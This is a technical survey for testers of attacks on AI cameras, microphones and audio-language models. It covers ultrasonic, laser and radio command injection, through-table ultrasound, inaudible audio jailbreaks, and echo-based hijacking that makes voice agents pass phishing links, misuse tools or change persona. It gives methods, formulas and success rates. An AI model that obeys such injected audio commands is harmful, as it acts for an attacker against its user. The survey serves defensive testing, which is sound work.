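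The main weakness of precise attacks is that they are hard to repeat. The energy that reaches the circuit changes with distance, angle and position, so these attacks mostly work on targets that stay still. In almost all of them, the attacker also watches the sensor's output while adjusting the signal. Spoiling the picture requires neither precise timing nor this feedback, so disruption is the more realistic threat to a camera.

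The reviewers consider distances nearly impossible to compare between studies because the equipment and set-ups differ so much. They want researchers to report the target's orientation, casing and operating state, a voltage measured at a fixed point in the circuit, and the success rate over repeated trials within a stated time. A buyer can ask a test laboratory for the same details. If a camera passes at one angle, the tester should turn it, move its cables and repeat the test, preferably in a shielded room so that the interference doesn't reach other equipment.

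### Blur from a disturbed stabiliser

*Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) showed that sound can blur the picture from a stationary camera. The sound makes part of the stabiliser's motion sensor resonate, and the stabiliser then corrects for a movement that never happened. Lu and colleagues distinguish blur along a line, outwards from the centre and around the centre, depending on the false movement.

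A simple estimate shows when this matters. If the sensor reports a false rotation of $\omega$ radians per second and the stabiliser moves the lens to cancel it, the picture smears by about

$$b \approx f\,\omega\,t_{\text{exp}}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length expressed in pixels. With $f = 1{,}000$ and a false rotation of 0.5 radians per second, an exposure of 20 milliseconds gives a smear of 10 pixels, enough to erase a small sign. In sunlight, with an exposure of 1 millisecond, the smear is half a pixel. Testers should therefore run this attack in dim light, where the camera is most exposed to it.

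Some stabilisers shift or crop the finished frame in software instead of moving the lens. In these, false motion readings make the video jump or warp, though each frame may stay sharp.

### Using the raw frame to locate the fault

When a model gives a wrong answer during a test, the tester needs to know whether the camera produced a false image or the model misinterpreted an accurate one. The processed image is poor evidence because colour correction, noise reduction and compression may have hidden traces of the test signal or created similar marks. The tester should save the raw frame as it reaches the processor, the final image the model receives, and the camera's record of exposure, transmission errors and motion.

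| Cause | Raw frame | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | A patch of pixels at the maximum value | Exposure suddenly shortens |
| Projection onto a surface | A true record of the lit scene | A second camera shows the same pattern |
| Near-infrared light | A bright patch that nobody at the scene saw | A camera with a stronger infrared filter shows less of it |
| Flash on a rolling shutter | Complete, with bright bands | No transmission errors |
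| Interference on the data link | Rows missing or out of place | Transmission errors in the log |
| Interference in the analogue stage | Complete, with false values | No transmission errors |
| Sound at a stabiliser that moves the lens | Blurred | Motion recorded while the camera was clamped |
| Sound at a stabiliser that works in software | Often sharp | Motion recorded, final image shifted or warped |

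Jiang and colleagues used this kind of evidence to find the cause of the purple stripes. A normal raw file from their test camera had 384,000 bytes for 480 rows. During an attack, one file had 380,928 bytes, about four rows short, and the log filled with transmission errors. The loss could not be detected from the size of the finished picture, which still had its full height.

The raw frame has already crossed the data link, so testers cannot always tell from it alone whether a fault is in the chip or the cable. Many image chips can send a built-in digital test pattern. If the pattern arrives damaged under interference, the fault is in the link. If it arrives intact while ordinary pictures show false colours, the fault is earlier, in the optics or the analogue stage.

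The tester can then run the model on the saved images without any attack signal present. If a robot's model misses a person and also misses them in a clean frame of the same scene, the attack did not cause the error. If it misses the person only in a frame with bands, the bands caused the error, though the model may still be what needs fixing if a human can easily recognise the person between them. When the attack projects a picture of an obstacle onto the road, the raw frame is accurate, and the model's error is to treat the picture as a solid object.

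Continuous raw recording takes a lot of storage. Even the small frames in Jiang's test would take up about 11.5 megabytes per second at 30 frames per second. It is usually enough to record in a loop and save the few seconds before and after each wrong answer, plus some frames from trials in which nothing went wrong.

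## Testing microphones with signals people cannot hear

Ultrasound (sound above about 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing) can appear in a microphone's recording as an ordinary voice command, because the microphone's analogue circuit is nonlinear. The recording may therefore not show what kind of signal disturbed the microphone, whereas a camera's raw frame often does.

### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

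The attacker uses a recorded voice to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone, the *carrier*, much as an AM radio station does with its radio wave. A single 1 kHz tone can stand in for the voice. With a carrier of 30 kHz, the signal in the air is

$$s(t) = \big[1 + m\cos(2\pi f_m t)\big]\cos(2\pi f_c t),$$

where $f_c$ is 30 kHz and $f_m$ is 1 kHz. The modulation depth $m$ is 0.5, so the carrier's strength rises and falls by half. This signal contains only three frequencies, 29, 30 and 31 kHz. A perfectly linear microphone would output the same three, and its filter would remove them.

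Real microphones also respond slightly to the square of the sound. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, describe the output as

$$v(t) = A\,s(t) + B\,s^2(t),$$

where $A$ is the ordinary gain and $B$ measures the nonlinearity. Squaring the carrier produces a constant and a tone at 60 kHz, because $\cos^2\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\cos 2\theta)$. The part of the squared term that stays at low frequencies is therefore

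$$\tfrac{B}{2}\big[1 + m\cos(2\pi f_m t)\big]^2 = B\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{m^2}{4}\Big) + Bm\cos(2\pi f_m t) + \tfrac{Bm^2}{4}\cos(4\pi f_m t).$$

| Frequency | Comes from | Strength when $m = 0.5$ | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Squared term | 0.5625 $B$ | A constant offset that carries no sound |
| 1 kHz | Squared term | 0.5 $B$ | Passes the filter as the attacker's tone |
| 2 kHz | Squared term | 0.0625 $B$ | Passes the filter as distortion |
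| 29, 30 and 31 kHz | Linear term | 0.25 $A$, $A$ and 0.25 $A$ | The filter removes it |
| 58 to 62 kHz | Squared term | At most 0.5625 $B$ | The filter removes it |

The unwanted 2 kHz tone is an eighth as strong as the 1 kHz tone, because their ratio is $m/4$. For a real voice $v(t)$, *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the low-frequency output as $\tfrac{B}{2}(v^2 + 2v + 1)$. The term $2v$ is the speech, and $v^2$ is distortion that mixes every pair of frequencies in the voice.

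The 1 kHz tone is already a 1 kHz voltage when the converter measures it. A digital filter that removes everything above 20 kHz has almost no effect, because the analogue filter has already removed the carrier. A digital filter that removed the 1 kHz tone would also remove part of the user's speech. Blocking the ultrasound itself requires a barrier before the nonlinear stage.

Range is a problem for the attacker because, by the same equation, the strength of the recovered speech depends on the square of the ultrasound's strength. Halving the ultrasound's strength at the microphone cuts the speech to a quarter of its strength. More power helps only up to a point, since the attacker's loudspeaker is also nonlinear and at high power begins to emit the command audibly.

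The equation is less useful for predicting what a particular device will do. On a Nexus 7 tablet, Zhang and colleagues found carrier frequencies at which the second and third multiples of the recovered tone were stronger than the tone itself. A squared term alone makes the second multiple at most a quarter as strong as the tone and produces no third multiple. Testers therefore have to try a range of carrier frequencies on each model.

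### DolphinAttack

*DolphinAttack* used this effect on 16 device models with seven speech recognition systems, including Siri and Alexa. The team made phones place calls, switched one to airplane mode and changed the destination in an Audi's navigation system. They counted a command as successful only if the device recognised every word. The table shows the greatest attack distances for some of the devices.

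| Device | Wake-up phrase | Command after waking |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 110 cm | 175 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 164 cm | 111 cm |
| Samsung Galaxy S6 Edge | 56 cm | 36 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 12 cm | 18 cm |
| LG Nexus 5X | 11 cm | 6 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | 2 cm | Never |

Four of these devices ran Siri but their ranges differed greatly, so the microphone and its circuit mattered more than the assistant. A result for one phone is therefore poor evidence about another model from the same maker. Two iPhone SE units behaved alike, which gives some support for testing only one unit of each model.

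Background noise made the attack less reliable than it would be in a quiet laboratory. An Apple Watch obeyed a command to turn on airplane mode in every trial with office noise, in 80% of trials with café noise and in 30% with simulated street noise. The shorter wake-up phrase still worked in 90% of trials with the street noise. Voice matching gave limited protection. After the team trained Siri on one synthetic voice, 35 of 89 other synthetic voices also woke it.

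Song and Mittal found the same weakness independently. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), they report success in every trial against an Android phone at 3 metres and in 80% of trials against an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. Roy and colleagues then divided the signal among many loudspeakers, so that none was driven hard enough to make the command audible. According to Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, this attack worked from 7.6 metres. A later comparison by Xiao and colleagues includes attacks from about 20 metres, so the short distances in the table can no longer be taken as the maximum range.

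### Lasers at the microphone

In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) varied the brightness of a laser to match a recorded voice and aimed it at the microphone's opening. The microphone's output followed the brightness, and the device treated the result as speech.

The team tested 17 products, and all of them accepted laser commands at close range. A device passed only if it recognised each of four commands three times in a row. A laser at the power US rules allow for laser pointers worked on two smart speakers at 110 metres, the length of the longest corridor available. A laser 12 times as powerful worked on most of the smart-home devices at 50 metres, but on the phones only at 5 to 10 metres. The speakers accepted any voice by default, but the team had trained each phone on the voice used for the commands, so the phone results don't show that a stranger's voice would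 work.

The attack worked through a closed window, but the attacker needs a direct view of the microphone. The attacker can often also see whether the attempt succeeded, because most smart speakers light up when they accept a command. In the distance tests, the device stood still on a tripod, so the results may not apply to a robot that moves around a room.

For years it was unclear why microphones respond to light. Cyr, Sumaria and colleagues (2025), in *How Lasers Exploit Photoacoustic and Photoelectric Phenomena*, tested eight microphones with several colours of laser and used a vacuum chamber to remove the effect of air. In seven of the eight, blue light acted mainly by heating the air inside the microphone, which expanded and pushed on the diaphragm. Infrared light passed through the diaphragm more easily and created a current in the chip behind it. In six of the eight, the signal from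 this current was 2 to 100 times as strong as that from heating.

Sugawara's team had found blue and red light about equally effective on one microphone and considered colour unimportant. The newer results show that testing with only a blue laser could badly underestimate the risk. They also explain why covering the chip with opaque resin is only a partial fix, since the resin blocks the current but not the heated air. Infrared also helps the attacker because nobody in the room sees a spot on the device.

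### Radio interference in the wiring

The earliest founding result came from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. In *Injection de commandes vocales sur ordiphone*, Lopes Esteves and Kasmi (2015) exploited a phone's headphone cable, which also serves as an FM radio antenna. They put phones with their original headsets in a shielded enclosure and transmitted a radio wave that carried sound. The phones recorded the sound as if it had come from the headset's microphone. A different signal imitated a press of the headset button, which activated the voice assistant.

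This attack required a field strength at the phone close to the maximum that health guidelines recommend, so the attacker needs a powerful transmitter or must be close to the phone. Lopes Esteves and Kasmi gave neither a range nor a success rate, so their work shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work in an office. Unplugging the headset removes this antenna, though it does not protect every phone. In *Remote and Silent Voice Command Injection on a Smartphone through Conducted IEMI*, the same researchers sent commands through the mains supply and through a USB cable connected to a computer. A tester should therefore repeat the radio tests with each cable owners normally connect, including the charger.

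### VRIFLE: changing a command while its user speaks

All these attacks work best when nobody is talking. For *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* (2024), Li, Zeng and colleagues sent ultrasonic commands to four phones 50 centimetres away and checked the transcripts letter by letter. When only the attack was playing, the average error was 10.8%. When a user's voice played at the same time, it interfered with the command and the error rose to 96%, even though the team had increased the attack's power.

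Their own attack, VRIFLE, uses an adversarial example in place of a spoken command. A computer searches for a sound that makes the recogniser produce the attacker's text whatever the user happens to say. In simplified form, it solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\ell\big(f(x + T(\delta_\tau)),\, y^{*}\big)\big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the added sound, $\tau$ is when it starts, and $x$ is a user's sentence. $T$ is the distortion that the ultrasound and the microphone introduce, $f$ is the recogniser, and $\ell$ measures how far its transcript is from the attacker's text $y^{*}$. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many sentences and starting times, just as expectation over transformation averages over views of a printed pattern. Earlier audio attacks had to keep $\delta$ quiet or brief so that people would not notice it, but VRIFLE does not, because people cannot hear the ultrasound.

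VRIFLE plays sounds people cannot hear while someone is talking to a voice assistant, which changes the words the assistant recognises. One such sound altered the recognition of 18,956 sentences that had not been used to create it, and another silenced up to 27,531. Silencing the user matters because people tend to talk for longer than the attacker's command lasts, and the leftover words would spoil it. The attack worked from up to 10 metres away. Because the owner expects the device to light up and respond after a request, an unwanted action also attracts less suspicion than it would in a silent room.

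VRIFLE is a white-box attack, so it is a smaller threat to products with closed recognisers. It also requires a recording device like the victim's. But if a tester can obtain the product's own recogniser, the failure of ordinary ultrasound during speech should not reassure them, because VRIFLE was designed to work during speech with that access.

### SUAD: ultrasound through a table

A cover over a device or a screen in front of it can block a laser or a beam of ultrasound in air. SUAD avoids these barriers by sending the ultrasound through furniture. The attacker hides a small vibrating device under a table, and the vibrations travel through the tabletop to a phone lying on it.

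A solid surface distorts speech more than air does, because different frequencies travel through it at different speeds. In a thin plate, the speed rises with the square root of the frequency:

$$v(f) \propto \sqrt{f}.$$

In the earlier example, the 31 kHz part would travel about 3% faster than the 29 kHz part. The parts of the signal therefore arrive at different times, which distorts the speech the microphone recovers. SurfingAttack, an earlier attack through solid surfaces, did not correct for this. SUAD estimates the distance to the phone from the sound the phone makes when its owner puts it down, then alters the command in advance so that travelling through the table partly reverses the changes. It also imitates the owner's voice.

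Liu and colleagues report median success rates above 89.8% for waking the voice assistant across six smartphones. Waking an assistant is easier than making it carry out a sensitive command, so these rates are a rough upper limit on how often a harmful command would succeed. The attacker also needs prior access to the table and recordings of the owner. These conditions are realistic for a meeting room or a shared desk, but less so for a private kitchen.

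A tester can check whether the signal travels through the tabletop by placing the device on several materials and then holding it just above the surface. If the success rate falls sharply when the device is lifted, most of the signal was arriving through the table. Some of the signal may still reach the lifted device, because the tabletop also radiates sound into the air.

### Sirens' Whisper: long requests to language models

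The early attacks needed only a few words, such as an order to open a door. A language model can act on a long and detailed request, which is harder to send because any distorted word may change the meaning. In *Sirens' Whisper* (USENIX Security 2026), Ling, Hu and colleagues measured how ordinary loudspeakers and microphones distort sound near the upper limit of hearing and corrected for the distortion in advance. They used the method to send jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safety rules.

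The main measure is non-refusal, the share of harmful requests that the model agreed to answer. Each figure below comes from 50 requests, recorded with a phone 1 metre from the loudspeaker. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

| Model | What the model received | Best non-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Air | A transcript | 94% |
| Grok-4 | A transcript | 78% |
| DeepSeek | A transcript | 78% |
| GLM-4-Voice | The sound | 98% |
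| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | The sound | 58% |

The 94% in the paper's summary is 47 out of 50 requests, from the most successful of four versions of the attack. GLM-4-Air is a text model, so the team sent the recording to a commercial transcription service and gave the model the text. The result therefore does not show that a finished voice product would have accepted the signal. Such a product might have ignored the sound because no one had activated it, or rejected it after checking the speaker's voice. The models are also more than a year old.

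The evidence about the channel is stronger than the evidence about any one model. With Grok-4, the non-refusal rate fell only from 78% to 76% when the distance grew from 1 to 4 metres, and it stayed between 72% and 78% with background noise or conversation. Only 2% to 4% of the transcribed words were wrong in the noise tests. An older jailbreak method sent over the same channel did slightly better against DeepSeek than the team's own method, at 82%. The channel therefore doesn't depend on one way of wording a request, and someone could also use it for prompt injection.

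To test whether people could hear the signal, the team played 32 adults two labelled samples, one with the hidden signal and one with only background sound, then asked them to match an unlabelled sample to one of the two. They were right 47.5% to 52.5% of the time, depending on the background, and guessing would give 50%. However, the participants were 21 to 63 years old, and part of the signal was below 20 kHz. The *DolphinAttack* team had avoided 18 to 20 kHz because children can hear it, so young children might hear the signal even though these adults did not.

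### Sound below the range of hearing

People also hear little or nothing below about 20 Hz, the range called *infrasound*. *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether a low-frequency waveform that carries no command could disrupt audio-language models. The researchers used Qwen2.5-Omni to compute one fixed waveform, then applied it unchanged to that model and five others.

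The largest fall was 67 percentage points, when StepAudio2 Mini had to name the emotion in a speaker's voice. The table compares the waveform with Gaussian noise (a random hiss) of the same average strength. The general test consists of questions about speech, sounds and music.

| Model | Emotion: clean | Emotion: Gaussian noise | Emotion: infrasound | General: clean | General: Gaussian noise | General: infrasound |
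|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepAudio2 Mini | 75% | 12% | 8% | 70.0% | 60.7% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47% | 12% | 8% | 73.3% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 40% | 17% | 12% | 73.7% | 61.7% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 29% | 12% | 8% | 74.7% | 57.3% | 59.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 18% | 9% | 10% | 71.7% | 61.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT-audio-mini | 9% | 2% | 0% | 61.0% | 51.0% | 50.0% |

Hiss alone accounted for 63 of the 67 points that StepAudio2 Mini lost. On the general questions, infrasound lowered accuracy by an average of only 1.2 points more than Gaussian noise, and the difference was not statistically significant. Recorded everyday noise did about as much damage. The design of the waveform therefore explains little of the damage. GPT-audio-mini's fall to zero means little, because the model was right only 9% of the time with clean sound.

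Any danger from the waveform would come from people not noticing it as it plays, but Zhang and colleagues only simulated the playback. They added the waveform to the recordings digitally instead of playing it to a microphone in a room, and they set its strength in digital units that do not correspond to a known sound pressure. They cite experiments in which phone microphones picked up infrasound from explosions, though the microphones weakened and distorted it. They also acknowledge that an ordinary laptop or phone loudspeaker may be unable to produce the waveform at the necessary level.

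The listening test has a similar gap, because its low ratings could partly reflect the playback equipment. On a scale from 1 (inaudible) to 7, 112 students rated the altered recordings 1.33 on average and the clean ones 1.17. They listened through consumer headphones or loudspeakers, which may have reproduced very little of the infrasound. An over-the-air test would need a source built for very low frequencies, a sensor to measure the pressure at the microphone, and the same trial repeated with hiss at a matched level.

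### Controls for a tester

The tester should begin by speaking the command aloud in the voice the attack will use. If the device does not respond, perhaps because it recognises only its owner, the tester cannot conclude anything about the microphone from a failed ultrasonic attack. As a second control, the tester should play the carrier without any speech. If the device wakes up or malfunctions, it is reacting to something other than the hidden command.

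A loudspeaker playing an ultrasonic command may also leak a faint audible version of it. This can make the attack seem more effective than it is, because the device may be responding to ordinary audible speech. Human listeners can't reliably rule this out, since a sensitive microphone can pick up sounds they miss. A measurement microphone designed for ultrasound can record both audible sound and ultrasound, and show whether any speech was already in the air. Measuring the ultrasound also helps protect people in the room, because ultrasound strong enough for these attacks can exceed 100 decibels without anyone hearing it.

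The product's own recording doesn't reliably show whether a high-frequency signal was present. When Ling and colleagues examined recordings from three devices, one still contained the signal, but the other two had filtered it out. The tester should still save the recording, along with the transcript and the device's log of actions. If the recording contains a clear command but no speech was audible in the room, this suggests that the microphone turned the inaudible signal into the command. If the device then did nothing, a later stage stopped the attack, but the microphone still failed the test.

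Most devices have several microphones, and an attack aimed at one may miss the most sensitive one. The tester should try each microphone, first in a quiet room and then with someone speaking. If the device can unlock doors or make purchases, the test should continue until the door unlocks or the purchase goes through, or the attempt fails. Sugawara's team found that some systems required a PIN before carrying out a sensitive command but did not limit the number of guesses.

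## Testing microphones with disguised or overlapping sound

Sound at audible frequencies can also carry a command that people don't notice, and blocking ultrasound from the microphone does not protect against it.

### How a command hides in audible sound

One method is to add a small computed change $\delta$ to a recording $x$. Researchers usually express its size as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

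$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}.$$

A change 20 decibels (dB) below the recording has a hundredth of its energy, but people may still hear it as hiss. Some attackers reduce the hiss through masking. A loud tone makes weaker tones at nearby frequencies hard to hear, so the attacker's computer puts as much of the change as possible at those frequencies.

A second method changes the recording's echo. In a room, each sound reaches the listener directly and then again as a series of weaker reflections. An attacker can imitate this with

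$$x'(t) = \sum_k h_k\, x(t-k),$$

where $h_k$ is the strength of the reflection that arrives after a delay of $k$. The computer starts from the echo of a real room and adjusts the $h_k$ until the model gives the wrong response. The result contains no separate layer of hiss, and a listener may simply assume that someone made the recording in a different room.

The other two methods use speech. In one, the attacker plays a spoken command while someone else is talking, so that people attend to the main speaker. In the other, the command is in a form that the model can interpret but the listener can't, such as a foreign language or very fast speech. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia et al., 2019) described an early version, in which noise kept people, but not machines, from recognizing a command.

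### AudioHijack

AudioHijack, which Chen and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, uses the echo method. The attacker alters a recording that a user will later give to an assistant, such as a meeting to transcribe or music to identify. For each of 13 audio-language models, the team made ten altered 15-second recordings, one for each target response. The targets included refusals, false claims and phishing links. The team then tested each recording with 100 user requests that they had not used to create it, so the 13,000 trials used only 130 altered recordings.

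On average, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against 12 of the models. The exception was SpeechGPT, where it succeeded 15% to 42% of the time, depending on the attacker's aim. SpeechGPT represents all sound with about 1,000 audio tokens, while comparable models have over 16,300, so the attacker has fewer inputs to choose from.

Three of the models could also call tools. Across all six kinds of misbehaviour, including tool misuse, the average success rate was 79% to 96%. The lowest individual rate was 59%, for an attack that required Voxtral-Mini to look up the user's calendar and then email the entries to the attacker. This attack often failed because the model asked the user for confirmation before sending the email.

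Chen and colleagues altered audio files using white-box access to these models. They did not play anything through a loudspeaker, and they left tests on phones and smart speakers to future work.

The evidence that people would miss the change is also indirect. CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* presented the attack as silent, but the team scored the disguise with formulas rather than human listeners. For speech, the signal-to-noise ratio was 29 dB, compared with 22 dB for the better of two methods that add a change directly. However, the team measured the 29 dB against a copy that already had a natural echo, not against the original recording, so someone who knew the original might notice the echo.

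### Why one recording works for many requests

A language model produces each new word by giving different weights, called attention, to the pieces of its input. More attention to the user's request leaves less for the altered audio. When an attack failed on a new request, Chen and colleagues found that attention had shifted from the audio to the request.

The researchers used expectation over transformation to compute each recording over many different user requests. They also penalised any version of the recording that received too little attention while the model was producing the attacker's response. As a result, the audio dominates the model's answer whatever the user asks.

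Computing a recording over many requests accounts for most of the improvement in how often it works on new ones. In a test on Voxtral-Mini, recordings computed for a single pair of requests worked on 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the aim, while those computed over many requests worked on more than 77%. Adding the attention penalty raised the success rate of recordings computed over many requests by 1 to 14 percentage points. Recordings computed over only 20 requests still worked on at least 64% of new ones, so keeping users' requests secret is a weak defence.

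The attack also weakens in long recordings, which dilute the model's attention to the altered audio. In one-minute clips, altering 15 seconds succeeded in 97% of trials against the smallest model. In ten-minute clips, success fell to 58%, but altering 30 seconds raised it to 89%.

### Transfer to commercial voice agents

The team then sent altered files to three commercial agents through their programming interfaces. The table gives the success rates.

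| Aim | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that it cannot hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Give false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Change its persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The first two agents are commercial versions of models that the team could download and study, so they are an easy test of transfer. Voxtral Small is a harder test because its language model is larger than Voxtral Mini's, although the two share an audio encoder. Its average success rate across the six aims is about 45%, compared with 72% to 75% for the other two. A newly made recording would succeed somewhat less often than these figures, because Chen and colleagues sent only files that had already worked on their own computers.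 The study offers little evidence about products whose encoder an attacker cannot obtain.

### What echo and noise cost the attacker

A file reaches the model unchanged. A sound played in a room arrives as

$$y(t) = \sum_k r_k\, x'(t-k) + n(t),$$

where $x'$ is the attacker's recording, $n$ is background noise and the $r_k$ describe the room's echo together with the distortion from the loudspeaker and the microphone. Ordinary speech usually survives this, but a computed change can depend on fine detail that echo smears and noise covers.

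In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) tested computed noise on Qwen2-Audio. When they gave the model the noise as a file, it produced a chosen phrase in every trial. When they played such noise from a laptop and recorded it with a phone, the attack never worked. They then computed the noise to work across many distorted copies of itself. Using random time shifts, with or without added background noise, left the success rate at zero. Combining time shifts with randomly removed frequency bands raised it to 70%, and using all three distortions raised it to 100%.

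That 100% is weaker evidence than it looks because the ten trials were ten runs of the model with different random seeds, and the team did not report repeated playbacks, the distance or the type of room. When the researchers changed the recorded sound's sample rate by 20% in either direction, the attack failed every time, although the original file still worked.

In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) computed a disguised command using more than 700 simulated rooms, played it ten times through a portable loudspeaker and recorded it with a laptop. A trial counted as a success only if the transcript matched the chosen text exactly. The table shows the results when he left out parts of the simulation.

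| Simulation used to compute the sound | Exact transcripts in 10 playbacks | Wrong words | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room echo, time shifts and device response | 4 | 9% | 11.5 hours |
| Without device response | 2 | 20% | 8.2 hours |
| Without time shifts | 1 | 24% | 5.0 hours |
| Without room echo | 0 | 87% | 1.1 hours |

Time shifts matter because the recogniser cuts sound into short windows, and the attacker can't know where the cuts will fall. Echo weakened the attack most. With four successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the differences between the first three rows could be chance. The low share of wrong words in the first row is more informative, because it means most of the command got through even when the transcript wasn't perfect.

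All four versions used some masking to make the sound less noticeable, but people still heard it as noise. The full simulation without masking produced no exact transcripts. Protopopov credits masking with the improvement, though he had expected it to weaken the attack. But the unmasked version had only one hour of computation, so the masked version's extra ten hours may explain part of the gain. More masking would have taken far longer, and he stopped after about two days.

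In a test described in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), researchers played 100 sentences through a loudspeaker, with and without the attack, and recorded them with smartphones. The recogniser got 7.45% of words wrong in the clean sentences and 78.23% in the altered ones, so playback alone explains few of the errors. The researchers measured how many words were wrong, not whether the recogniser produced a command the attacker had chosen.

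### Attacking speech as it happens

An attacker who wants to disrupt live speech cannot compute a change for words that nobody has spoken yet. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, tried to solve this by predicting the words. Their system records one to four seconds of speech, transcribes it and uses a language model to predict how the sentence will continue. A small network then turns the audio and the text into three seconds of disruptive noise, at 20 dB below the speech.

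In the best case, this raised the share of wrong words in Wav2Vec 2.0's transcripts from 2% to 35.6%. That result assumes computation takes no time. The actual system took 0.56 to 0.73 seconds on a data-centre processor, almost all of it spent on the prediction. The table shows the share of wrong words when the system listened for one second.

| Delay before the noise starts | With predicted text | With audio only | Fixed noise, computed in advance |
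|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 35.6% | 15.2% | 17.4% |
| 0.5 s | 16.3% | 19.6% | 14.9% |
| 1.0 s | 18.9% | 14.5% | 17.2% |

Only the delay in the last row is long enough for the system the researchers built. There, prediction was less than two points better than a fixed noise that requires no listening. Averaged over all four listening times at that delay, prediction scored 17.0% and the fixed noise 12.2%, so prediction may help somewhat. A faster language model would shorten the delay, but the reason for the gain is also uncertain. When Xie and colleagues replaced the prediction with a transcript of the actual next words, the best-case result fell to 23.5%. If the gain came from knowing the future words, the true ones should have worked at least as well.

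The noise had almost no effect on Whisper-small, a recogniser with a different design that can use context to correct damaged sounds. All these tests used audio files, and testing with playback in a room was left to future work. For now, a tester should prioritise fixed noise over predictive noise, because it is simpler and nearly as effective at realistic delays.

### Commands played while the user speaks

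Spoken commands avoid much of this difficulty, because speech recognisers and audio-language models are built to understand speech despite echo and imperfect timing. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tests commands that overlap with a user's request. The attacker has no access to the model's internals and cannot control what the user says.

The team wrote 200 pairs, each with a request and a harmful command, for settings such as banking and the smart home. They disguised the commands in ten ways, mixed them with the requests and gave the results to 11 agents, which could call simulated tools in a sandbox. Another model, Qwen-Max, helped judge which instruction each agent had followed.

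Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average attack success rate, 69.1%, and the average across all 11 agents was 49.4%. Both figures include two methods that use inaudible sound. Without those two methods, Gemini's average is about 64%. The table shows the eight audible disguises.

| Disguise | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o-audio | Average of 11 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsed sound | 91.0% | 77.0% | 75.5% |
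| Foreign language | 90.5% | 82.5% | 72.4% |
| Dialect | 70.5% | 53.0% | 56.2% |
| Noise-like texture | 74.0% | 45.0% | 49.0% |
| Changed speed | 78.5% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Scrambled frequencies | 66.0% | 40.0% | 33.0% |
| Inverted frequencies | 26.0% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Whisper | 16.0% | 4.5% | 5.8% |

A low attack success rate can mean that an agent understands little. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed the attacker in only 27% of trials, but it completed just 42% of users' requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Average attack success also ranged from about 20% to 61% depending on how the command opened. A test with one disguise and one phrasing could therefore miss most of the risk.

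The user's own request usually fails during these attacks, which is a risk for the attacker because the user may become suspicious. Gemini 3 Pro completed only 41% of users' requests under attack. When the command covered more than three quarters of the user's speech, completion across the agents often fell below 20%, although the attack worked at least as well as it did with less overlap. The benchmark has no trials with harmless overlapping speech, so it's unclear how many of these failures are due to the command itself and how many would occur with any second voice.

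### Distance, angle and listeners

Liu and colleagues also played mixed audio in real rooms, repeating each combination of conditions 20 times. At half a metre, the average success rate fell from 69% with the source directly in front of the device to 28% at a right angle to it. Some combinations still worked about half the time at a right angle, so a device that faces away from the attacker is not necessarily safe.

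The evidence for longer distances is limited. The team tested foreign-language commands on three unnamed models at 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres and reported one outcome for each combination. Ten of the 12 attempts succeeded. Against one model, the attack failed at 3 metres but succeeded at 4 and 5, which shows that a single attempt is weak evidence.

To find out what people notice, the team recruited 20 volunteers aged 20 to 40 from their own laboratory, and each completed 30 trials with a commercial smartphone assistant. Many noticed the noise-like commands. When commands were disguised with dialect or similar methods, the volunteers often noticed a voice but didn't understand it. This kind of disguise depends on the listener, since a Spanish speaker would understand a command in Spanish.

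### What to measure and report

A tester should run the same recordings twice, once as files and once through a loudspeaker, and report the two success rates separately. The file result shows what could happen when a user uploads a recording or joins an online meeting, while the over-the-air result shows what someone in the room could do. A combined rate would hide a drop like the one Sadasivan and colleagues found, from 100% to zero.

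A report on over-the-air tests should give the number of separate playbacks, because running the model ten times on one recording measures the model's randomness, not the effect of the room. It should also describe the test conditions as fully as *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026) does. The researchers tested in a parked car with the engine off and the windows closed, and placed the microphone 18 inches directly in front of a studio loudspeaker. They recorded with professional equipment and with a phone that had its audio processing switched off. These conditions favour the attacker, so a tester should add trials with the engine running, the microphone off to one side and the product's normal noise reduction switched on.

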